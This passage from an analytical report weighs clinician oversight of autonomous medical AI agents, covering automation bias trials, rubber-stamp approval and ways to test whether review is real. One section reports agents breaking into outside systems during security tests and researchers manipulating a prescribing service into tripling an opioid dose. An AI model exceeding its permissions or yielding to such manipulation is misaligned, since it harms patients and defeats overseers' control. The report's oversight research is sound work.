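Wrongly removing a foot is usually much worse than wrongly waiting another day, but the accuracy argument counts all mistakes equally. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example can only halt an irreversible step for a second look, and that going ahead wrongly is 20 times as bad as delaying wrongly. The agent is still right 97 times in 100, and she still catches half of its three mistakes. Those 1.5 catches prevent as much harm as 30 needless delays cause, so her review does more harm than good only if she wrongly halts more than 30 of the 97 right choices, compared with 1.5 when all mistakes were equally bad.

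A doctor who isn't accurate enough to improve an agent's routine prescribing may therefore still be useful as a check before an amputation. None of the studies above tested this arrangement, since they let clinicians change the answer in either direction and mostly scored whether the final answer was right. The advantage also shrinks when delay is dangerous, as with a fast-spreading infection.

### Accuracy leaves out the patient's values

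For the man with the infected foot in the previous section, waiting a week was worth 70 on average and amputating today was worth 60. Another man with the same foot and the same odds might find a week of uncertainty so hard that he rates its two outcomes at 80 and 30. Waiting is then worth only 55 on average, so he should have the amputation today. An agent could get the odds exactly right for both men and still choose wrongly for one of them.

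Even a test score depends on judgements about what matters. Wu and colleagues count a moderate harm as eight times as bad as a mild one, and a severe harm as 24 times as bad. They chose these weights because the ranking of AI systems stayed stable under them, and some patients might weigh the harms differently.

In one of Wu and colleagues' sample cases, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug but wants to continue. In the answer they present as stronger, the AI cancels the next dose for now and refers her to an allergy specialist. In the weaker answer, it goes ahead with precautions, citing her wishes and her lack of alternatives. The specialists may well be right about the danger, but it is partly up to her to decide how much danger to accept for a chance of longer life.

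This argument supports the patient's authority, but not obviously the doctor's. An agent could ask the woman what she wants, and might have more time to listen than her oncologist. But many people facing such a choice don't yet know what they want, and the way someone asks can push them towards an answer. If the same agent asks about her wishes, recommends a treatment and then orders it, nobody else is in a position to notice if it has pushed her. A clinician who talks to her separately could notice, even if the clinician is worse at predicting how the drug will work. A later section on consent covers what patients must decide for themselves.

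### The agent may not have the facts

Goel (2026), a practising internist, writes in *Agentic AI in medicine* that an agent can't hear the crack in a patient's voice when she claims to be fine, or feel the cold sweat on her palm. He gives no evidence of how often such signs change a decision. But an agent can also miss more concrete facts. A nurse changing a dressing may see that an infected foot has begun to heal since the last photograph in the record, while an agent working from the record would still recommend amputating it.

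Human doctors also do plenty of their work at a distance. The cases in Wu's study come from electronic consultations, in which a specialist gives advice without meeting the patient. The specialist advises a doctor who knows the patient and can reject the advice. An agent could also advise from a distance, and could telephone the patient with more questions than a busy doctor would ask, but an agent that acts on its own conclusion removes the doctor's check. Wu and colleagues also had to add missing details to some cases before anyone could answer them fairly, and on a ward someone would have to notice that those details were missing.

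Telling the agent what the clinician has seen only partly solves the problem. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that when clinicians shared their own diagnoses and plans with an AI assistant, its advice changed, sometimes for the better and sometimes harmfully. It is safer to give the agent the observation ("the skin is pink this morning") than the conclusion ("I think the foot is healing").

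### One error can reach many patients

An agent that repeats a mistake can harm patients in every clinic that uses it, while a doctor who repeats it harms only some of her own. Suppose an agent renews 2,000 prescriptions a week and makes a mistake with one type of patient, who accounts for 1 renewal in 200. It would give ten patients a week the wrong drug. If the harm takes six weeks to show, 60 patients will have had the wrong drug before anyone looks for the cause. A doctor making the same mistake while renewing 40 prescriptions a week would have affected about one patient in that time.

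Defenders of autonomy can reply that 50 doctors have 50 different blind spots, which together may harm more people than the agent's single one. The agent's error is also easier to correct, because one update fixes it everywhere, whereas each doctor has to be corrected separately. This is a good reply for reversible decisions, since the clinic can call the 60 patients back, change their tablets and still end up with less harm overall. But if the agent had sent 60 people for irreversible operations, the update would help only future patients. Such errors are a reason to introduce an agent slowly wherever its actions are permanent and their harm takes a long time to appear.

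A second AI system can catch some of the first one's errors. Wu and colleagues found that models checked by models from other companies scored an average of 2.6 points higher than models that checked their own work. Chen and colleagues found that language models often disagree about the same patient, and their combined system improved by learning from these disagreements. But some patients were misjudged by at least ten models at the screening stage, and the combined system corrected only 39% of those errors. Because different models make some of the same mistakes, adding more models reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them.

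### Somebody has to answer, and be open to argument

A patient who is about to lose a foot may want to know why, and may have an objection nobody has considered. She needs someone who can explain the decision, listen to her and change the plan. Staff have a similar need. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that a nurse in Germany said she would need to know why the system was doing something and what she could do if she disagreed.

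But a doctor who signed a decision without understanding it can't explain it, though she may still be blamed for it. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues write that under American malpractice law, doctors can be liable both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring helpful advice. A hospital or a software company could accept liability instead, and would be better able to pay damages. The section on liability discusses who should be liable.

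Compensation comes after the harm, but the patient wants to argue before the operation. An agent might handle that conversation too, since it can give reasons and revise a plan, but it can't stake a professional reputation or a licence on those reasons. A surgeon who tells a patient that the foot can't be saved will have to defend that statement if it turns out to be false, which gives the patient some reason to believe it. This argument supports keeping the decision with a person who understands it and has the power to change it.

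### Agents sometimes exceed their permissions

In 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. None of these agents was doing clinical work, but Law360's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Healthcare Braces For Impact* reported in late September that such incidents were making the healthcare industry hesitate.

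The incidents are weak evidence of how often a prescribing agent would exceed its permissions. The agents involved were trying to hack computers and had tools for doing so, unlike a system that renews blood pressure tablets. But the incidents show that a limit may fail if it exists only in an agent's instructions. An agent told only to draft orders could still place one if it had a working login to the ordering system.

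A high accuracy score doesn't show how harmful an agent's errors are. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a test of web-browsing agents in which an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's credit card details both score zero. People can also manipulate an agent into exceeding its limits. Zikry mentions researchers who got an AI prescribing service to triple a dose of an opioid painkiller.

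Doctors exceed their authority too. A hospital could prevent the worst outcomes by withholding the ordering tool from the agent instead of requiring approval, but a person would then have to place the order, so a human would still make the decision.

### Who holds which view

The medical bodies' positions, as Aránguiz Dias and colleagues summarise them, are mainly about responsibility. The American Medical Association wants formal accountability at executive level, and the National Academy of Medicine, an advisory body, wants responsibilities clearly divided throughout a system's life. A hospital could satisfy both principles and still let an agent make irreversible decisions, as long as it had recorded who was responsible for the agent.

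Developers and researchers disagree about whether a human should approve each decision. Zikry wants AI to handle simple care directly, with independent evidence that it is safe before launch and a clear way to hold someone accountable when it causes harm. Wu and colleagues, some of whom consult for AI companies, expect clinicians to move from approving each output to auditing the system, because they think case-by-case review is "neither scalable nor cognitively sustainable". But the head of a healthcare AI start-up told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues that society has no appropriate framework for using something that is sometimes wrong in high-stakes settings without a human in the loop.

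That start-up head was one of 20 developers, researchers and clinicians whom Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed in the United States between August and December 2025. Nearly all described systems under constant human oversight, and one called current systems "0% autonomous". The professor of medicine said he could accept a moderate error rate in primary care, where a follow-up visit allows a correction, but not in an emergency room, where decisions often can't be reversed.

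The American government is funding more autonomous medical AI. Goel describes ADVOCATE, a programme run by the federal research agency ARPA-H to build one agent that adjusts heart patients' medicines at home and another that supervises clinical AI. The programme aims to get both authorised in about three years. Goel opposes letting high-risk agents work without a clinician who supervises them and can override them.

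Clinicians seem much more willing to delegate paperwork than judgement to AI agents. Mache and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. Few hospitals use such agents yet, so the answers were mostly expectations. Scheduling, documentation and coordination seemed suitable to delegate, but interviewees were more concerned about decisions involving risk or uncertainty. One physician wanted clear boundaries around "what must always stay human".

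The same clinicians expected to remain responsible whatever the agent did. Several doubted that the agent would save them work, since they would have to keep checking it. One nurse worried that she could never stop thinking about work after a shift because the system would still be running. Some feared losing control of their work, while others saw supervising the agent as a new part of the job. The participants were volunteers, so the interviews show the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

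### Which reasons would outlast better agents?

The need to catch errors shrinks as agents improve. If an agent is right 999 times in 1,000, a doctor who wrongly stops more than about 1 in 100 irreversible steps does more harm than good, even if a wrong operation is 20 times as bad as a needless delay. Missing facts would also matter less if agents could examine patients through cameras and sensors and interview them well. Neither improvement requires a better language model, and better hospital records would already reduce the need for a human check.

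With a more accurate agent, repeated errors would be rarer but might be no less serious. Hospitals would trust the agent with more patients, and rare errors take longer to notice, so an error could harm more people before anyone noticed it. The risk of the agent exceeding its permissions might also fall, but developers would find it hard to prove that it had fallen far enough. A thousand days without a violation are weak evidence about something that happens once in 10,000 days. Limits built into the ordering system would therefore remain sensible for irreversible actions long after the agent had a good record.

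Even if the agent never made a mistake, the decision would still depend on the patient's values, and someone would still have to answer for it. A man who knew exactly how his foot would heal would still have to decide whether to keep it, and he could reasonably want to argue with someone before losing it. But these two reasons require less of the doctor than present practice does. They require that the patient have a real choice before the irreversible step, and that someone with the power to stop the operation understand it well enough to defend it. The doctor wouldn't need to recalculate a dose that the agent almost always gets right.

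## Does a clinician's approval catch an agent's errors?

A doctor's approval protects patients only if she rejects wrong proposals far more often than right ones. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians wrong AI advice. The clinicians usually catch some errors but accept many others, including some they wouldn't have made alone.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security, distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a doctor approves too high a dose of warfarin. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

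An approval step lets the doctor reject a harmful action the agent proposes. It is less likely to catch something the agent has left out, because she sees only what the agent proposes. In an eye-tracking study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and its test set was designed to include many AI errors.

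People defer to other people much as they defer to AI systems. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. A consultant who signs a junior doctor's plan therefore runs a similar risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability, all of which a hospital can partly control.

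### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional advice from the language model GPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate such advice critically. Half received the model's own recommendations, and half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group exposed to errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time in the group exposed to errors and 90.5% of the time in the other.

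These scores average all six cases, so the drop was probably larger on the three with errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the results show that training didn't prevent the problem, but not whether it helped. Both groups also had AI advice, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below it.

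In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Visual explanations didn't remove the effect, though developers often suggest explanations as a way for doctors to check an AI system's reasoning.

Citations can both help and harm. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering each question, the physicians saw an AI's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

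When the physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when none of the passages seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. A passage can concern the right disease or drug without proving the answer, and the physicians couldn't reliably tell the difference. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random.

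A doctor can also assess a case correctly and still take the wrong action. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, breast imaging trainees who saw wrong AI risk estimates changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly. This matters for agents because the clinicians who approve their work have to judge actions as well as diagnoses.

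### Does experience help?

Experienced clinicians are better at resisting wrong advice, but how much better varies. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI tool. On some scans, the tool marked harmless features as aneurysms.

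| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right advice, then wrong advice | Brain scans rated unremarkable: no AI, then a false AI finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7%, then 19.8% | 63.3%, then 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3%, then 24.8% | 60.0%, then 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3%, then 45.5% | 63.3%, then 63.3% |

False findings had no visible effect on the most experienced aneurysm readers, but each figure for them comes from only 30 ratings. The most experienced mammogram readers still got more than half the cases wrong when the advice was wrong. Both studies suggest a hospital shouldn't leave approvals to the most junior doctor on the shift.

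### From experiments to ordinary work

These experiments contained far more wrong advice than a good product would give, which could bias the results in either direction. Doctors may become suspicious if every second case contains an error, but they have little reason to study the next proposal after approving 500 correct ones in a row. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of automation research finding that people who monitor a competent system become slow, disengaged and prone to reflexive approval.

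In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI help, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one 38 times (about 7%) and a wrong one to a correct one 29 times. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the experts were more likely than that to give in when the AI was wrong.

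Some evidence from real clinics suggests that physicians don't copy chatbot output wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received help from a chatbot before consultations. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing their clinical notes from those of physicians without that help. But comparing whole sets of notes can't show what the physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

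### Do clinicians lose skill?

A reviewer who relies on AI every day may become worse at noticing its errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the tool on some days and not on others.

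One study compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after doctors began using an AI tool. Before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so beginners' mistakes can't explain the result.

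Differences between the patients might explain the fall in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of the later patients were men, who have more. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. According to Particle.news' *AI Use in Colonoscopies Linked to Decline in Clinician Detection Skills*, the detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%. Since trials have generally found that such tools raise detection, something besides lost skill may have lowered both later rates.

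The study also can't show how much the change mattered for patients or whether it lasted. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination was almost identical in the two periods, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after, too few to compare. Budzyń and two co-authors later called the study hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about it.

In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) separate automation bias, a failure of judgement in the moment, from what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. This can be harmless, but it becomes unsafe if nobody keeps the skills needed when the tool fails. A doctor who stopped working out warfarin doses herself might lose the ability to recognise a wrong one. The colonoscopy study gives a reason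 to test this, but it didn't measure how well anyone reviews an agent's proposals.

### Approval in seconds

A reviewer can't catch errors in cases she doesn't read. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked whether Cigna accepted each test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials for mismatches in batches.

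Cigna disputed the reporting and said the process sped up payment for routine tests and applied to care patients had already received. The software was a simple matching program, not an AI agent, and some of the denials may have been correct. But 1.2 seconds isn't enough time to open a patient's record, so doctors can follow a rule that they must sign each decision without making the decisions themselves.

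### When does review reduce errors?

Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches an error, and *f* the chance that she overturns a correct proposal. If she replaces every error she catches with the right decision, the final error rate is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the errors the clinician misses, and the second is the errors she adds. The table shows what happens to 10,000 proposals from an agent that is wrong 2% of the time.

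| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct proposals overturned | Final errors | Total rejections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signs everything | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 (2%) | 0 |
| Weak (d = 40%, f = 1%) | 80 | 120 | 98 | 218 (2.18%) | 178 |
| Careful (d = 70%, f = 0.5%) | 140 | 60 | 49 | 109 (1.09%) | 189 |

The weak reviewer catches 80 errors but adds 98, so the patients would do slightly better without her. The careful reviewer nearly halves the number of errors. In general, review reduces errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the agent's error rate, *d* is the chance that the reviewer rejects a wrong proposal, and *f* is the chance that she rejects a right one. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to reject a wrong proposal as a right one.

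Chanda and colleagues' counts give a rough idea of real rates. The AI in their study was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, so *e* was 12.5%. The physicians' final decisions were right in 31 of those 92 cases, so *d* was about 34%. Their final decisions were wrong in 67 of the 644 cases in which the AI was right, so *f* was about 10%. The physicians' final error rate was 17.4%, compared with the 12.5% they would have had by accepting every AI answer.

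Physicians' own errors may explain why *d* was so low. In the same counts, the physician was already wrong before seeing the AI's answer in 44 of the 92 decisions in which the AI was wrong, and none of those 44 ended up right. Physicians who never switched to the AI's answer would still have caught only the other 48 errors, or 52%. They were answering exam-style questions about skin disease rather than approving an agent's orders, so the rates in a hospital could be very different.

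### Weighing errors by harm

To count a wrong irreversible act as worse than a needless delay, let *H* be the harm when a wrong act goes ahead and *W* the harm when a right one is wrongly withheld. Before counting the cost of the reviewer's time, review reduces total harm if

H/W > (1 − e)f / (ed)

For the weak reviewer, the right-hand side is 0.0098 divided by 0.008, or about 1.2. Her review therefore reduces harm if a wrong irreversible act is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a wrongly withheld one, even though she adds errors overall. Many operations would easily meet this condition, but a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke might not, because wrongly withholding it can do as much permanent damage as wrongly giving it.

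The reviewer's time is also limited. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals a month, 500 of them for irreversible actions, and is wrong in 2% of both the reversible and the irreversible cases. Suppose also that a needless delay or a wrong reversible action counts as one unit of harm, and a wrong irreversible action counts as 20.

If a doctor hurries through all 10,000 proposals, with *d* at 20% and *f* at 1%, she catches 38 reversible errors and two irreversible ones, which prevents 78 units of harm. But she also delays 98 correct proposals, so her review increases total harm by 20 units. If she instead reviews only the 500 irreversible proposals, with *d* at 70% and *f* at 0.5%, she catches seven errors, which prevents 140 units of harm, and causes two or three needless delays. At four minutes each, those 500 reviews would take about 33 hours a month, compared with 667 hours for all 10,000.

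The quantitative case for reserving review for irreversible steps depends partly on the assumption that hurried reviewers catch fewer errors. The evidence for that is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it did make their resulting estimates less accurate.

### The danger of false assurance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them. He also concluded that the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and shifts blame for mistakes from the institutions that adopted the algorithms to the people who were supposed to catch the mistakes.

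The reviewer who signs everything leaves the agent's error rate at 2%. If the hospital's managers assume that she is the careful reviewer, they will believe the rate is 1.09% and may let the agent do things they would forbid if it had no reviewer at all.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it. He writes about government, where officials may have less training for their decisions than doctors have for theirs. Results from the medical experiments are more mixed. Chanda's physicians resisted nearly all the wrong answers that had no convincing citation, but gave way in most cases when a citation seemed convincing. The second finding supports Green's demand for evidence.

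### Testing whether approval is real

Hospitals could begin by using the records their software already keeps to check how clinicians review an agent's proposals. Hsu and colleagues, writing about banks, propose that an agent should count as needing approval only if its logs show that reviewers take time over proposals and sometimes edit or reject them. If the logs show that reviewers accept proposals reflexively, they would classify the agent as more autonomous, regardless of its settings. By this standard, an agent whose orders a doctor approved in 1.2 seconds each would be acting largely on its own.

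Such records can help identify a reviewer who signs everything, but they are poor for distinguishing a weak reviewer from a careful one. In the table above, the weak reviewer rejects 178 proposals and the careful one 189, although the weak reviewer leaves twice as many errors. Approval times have a similar weakness, since a doctor can leave a proposal open while she answers the phone.

Planting errors is a direct way to measure how often clinicians catch them. Hsu and colleagues suggest periodically inserting wrong proposals and intercepting them before they take effect. In a hospital, the interception would have to be very reliable, because a planted overdose that reached the pharmacy could harm a patient. The planted errors must also be as hard to spot as the agent's own, or the test will overstate how often clinicians catch the agent's real errors.

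A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches mistakes. If a doctor catches 14 out of 20, her measured rate is 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. For a more precise estimate, a hospital would have to combine results over many months or many reviewers. It would also need a second clinician to check a sample of rejections, because planted errors don't measure how often reviewers overturn correct proposals.

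Another safeguard is to have the doctor record her own judgement before she sees the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but it doesn't eliminate it. The physicians in Chanda's study all recorded their judgements first and still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. Kadem and Al-Khazraji note in *Human-Clinical AI Agent Collaboration* that such techniques generally add to the doctor's mental effort, and this one also uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. The extra effort and time may be justified for 500 irreversible decisions a month, but hardly for 10,000 routine ones. The hospital could also learn from the recorded judgements how often doctor and agent disagree, and later which of them was right.

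Warnings on the screen can help too. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, including deliberate errors in three. Half also saw the model's general accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, combined from the ratings of three other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all the models were prone to the same error, however, a wrong answer could get a green light, which might mislead doctors as the convincing citations did.

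The time a proper review takes should limit a clinician's workload. If checking an irreversible order takes four minutes, nobody should have to approve more than 15 an hour, and the software can hold the rest or send them to a colleague. To preserve clinicians' skills, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. These measures are plausible, but researchers have not yet shown that clinicians who follow them still catch most errors after years of routine approvals.

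Suppose a hospital tests a doctor by planting wrong irreversible orders among the agent's, and she catches only one in five. The hospital could give her fewer cases, redesign the review screen and test her again. If she still catches so few, her approval shouldn't count as a reason to let the agent do more.

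## Which ways of working together have been proposed instead of full autonomy?

Researchers and companies have proposed at least seven ways to divide the work between doctors and an agent, besides having doctors approve every proposal or letting the agent run alone. A hospital could consider these if its doctors miss too many of the agent's errors. These arrangements differ in which step the human keeps and in who decides which cases the human sees. Most come from work on diagnosis, so we mostly have to infer how well they would suit irreversible treatment.

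### The agent takes the history and a doctor decides later

An agent can interview the patient and write up the case, leaving a doctor to decide what to tell the patient and what to do. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built from AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot. The "guardrailed" version asks about symptoms and medical history, lists possible diagnoses, and asks further questions to distinguish between them. It then gives the patient a summary to correct. It must not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment.

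After the chat, the system drafts a clinical note and a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and next steps. A doctor sees both beside the full transcript and can edit them. She then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. She can do this hours after the chat.

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 simulated cases. Actors played each patient three times, once with the chatbot, once with an early-career primary-care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like the chatbot, the human interviewers had to withhold advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed each case without knowing who had done the interview.

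In an automated rating, the chatbot's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Reviewers accepted the chatbot's draft message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Each review took a doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

The comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge. Physicians rarely take a history without giving their opinion, and these physicians had no training in doing so.

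The reviewers' edits didn't improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of the chatbot's cases, and made it worse in 21.7%. Independent physicians rated the reviewer's decision favourably in only half of the cases, and their usual complaint was poor editing. Some of this may reflect disagreement about what a note is for, since reviewers also edited with billing and later care in mind.

Reviewers were better at correcting details the chatbot had invented or got wrong. In one case, the chatbot overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered gallbladder inflammation less likely. A reviewer can find such a mistake in the transcript, but the transcript has no answers to questions the chatbot never asked. The chatbot covered only 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each case, though this was more than either human group covered. Some reviewers wanted an easier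 way to contact the patient themselves.

Real patients have since used AMIE at a primary-care clinic in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. This version did tell patients what might be wrong with them, with disclaimers, while a physician watched every chat live and could interrupt. No physician had to stop a chat. Among the 98 patients who attended their appointments, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 90% and ranked it first for 56%.

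AMIE still made errors. The supervising physician once had to correct it for describing a patient's past operation as upcoming. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the version of the study in The Lancet reported one invented statement and five cases that needed clinical clarification.

The Boston study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chats improved care. It also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a trial with the healthcare provider Included Health that could supply the missing comparison.

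The arrangement fails if the doctor never reads what the agent wrote. In Boston, clinicians reported in 16 of 60 surveys that they had not had a chance to review the transcript or summary before the appointment. The chatbot wasn't connected to the clinic's records, so research staff had to email the transcripts. In 57% of the other 44 surveys, clinicians thought the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did.

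This way of working suits irreversible treatment fairly well, because nothing happens to the patient's body until a doctor acts. But a patient can't unlearn what the AI tells them, just as a woman can't unlearn a genetic result. One Boston clinician thought a patient had become more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possibility. The guardrailed version avoids this problem by leaving such disclosures to the doctor.

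### The AI and the doctor do different work

Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argue that radiologists and AI should stop reading the same scans together. They say shared work leads radiologists either to trust the AI too much or to ignore it, as quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. Prahlada's *Beyond Assistance* lists the three versions of their proposal. In the AI-first version, the AI completes an early stage before the doctor takes over, and in the doctor-first version the order is reversed. In the third, the AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and they share the rest.

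Rajpurkar's evidence comes mainly from the study of 227 radiologists in which AI help produced no average gain. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* adds that help was most useful when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice made radiologists perform worse. Rajpurkar therefore suggests that AI should read the cases it is confident about and radiologists should read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure.

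That study tested AI as an assistant, so it is better evidence against shared reading than for separate roles. *From Tool to Teammate*, which tested when physicians should consult the AI, doesn't settle the matter either. Some physicians used the AI from the start, while others wrote their own answer first and then had to keep or revise it after seeing the AI's. Both orders helped, but in each the physician and the AI both worked on the whole case.

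When an AI handles a case alone, nobody can catch a mistake it makes confidently. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 chest X-rays and lets an AI report on the 600 that the AI finds clear-cut. If it is wrong about 1% of those, six patients get a wrong report that no radiologist has checked. Radiologists with a 2% error rate would have made 12 mistakes on the same X-rays, so the hospital may still be better off. But a patient whose tumour the AI missed might learn of it only when symptoms appeared.

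For irreversible decisions, dividing the work by stage is safer than dividing it by case. An AI could measure a tumour and collect the earlier scans, and a surgeon could then decide with the patient whether to remove the tumour. Dividing by case would leave the AI to handle some patients without a doctor, so every irreversible case would have to go to a person, however high the AI's confidence.

The largest role Rajpurkar imagines for AI is managing the range of tasks a senior trainee handles. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, he says of systems that could do this, "We're not there yet," and suggests that independent bodies may be needed to certify them.

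### The system learns which cases to hand over

Some systems learn from past cases how to divide new ones between AI and clinicians. An early example is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. It uses the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true result from each past case to learn the range of scores in which the AI was more reliable than clinicians. For a new patient, it accepts the AI's answer if the score falls within that range and otherwise defers to a clinician.

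More generally, for a case with confidence score *s*, the system should defer when

expected harm if the AI decides, given *s* > expected harm if a clinician decides, given *s* + cost of the clinician's time

The result depends on what counts as harm. The table shows invented results for 100 past decisions about an irreversible operation, all with similar confidence scores. As in earlier examples, wrongly going ahead is 20 times as bad as wrongly holding back.

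| Who decides | Wrongly went ahead | Wrongly held back | Total errors | Total harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2 | 1 | 3 | 41 |
| Clinicians | 1 | 4 | 5 | 24 |

A system that minimises errors would leave these cases to the AI, while one that minimises harm would give them to clinicians unless reviewing all 100 caused more than 17 units of harm.

Deferral works best if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, which isn't always the case. Brodeur and colleagues tracked the probabilities that AMIE assigned to each diagnosis during the Boston chats. Its uncertainty fell by a similar amount whether or not its final list contained the right answer. A system that learns from outcomes could learn not to rely on such confidence, but an agent that asks for help only when it is unsure would pass on too few of its mistakes.

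Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a more recent system that defers in a simpler way. It answers questions from community health workers in India over WhatsApp. When it can't answer, it sends the question to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. Their answers also improve the chatbot's knowledge base. Health workers ask the chatbot for advice, so its answers still reach patients through them.

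A learned rule can also become outdated if the hospital buys a new scanner or its clinicians get worse at a task they now rarely do. Clinicians might also do worse than their records suggest once the system sends them only difficult cases, since those records include easy ones.

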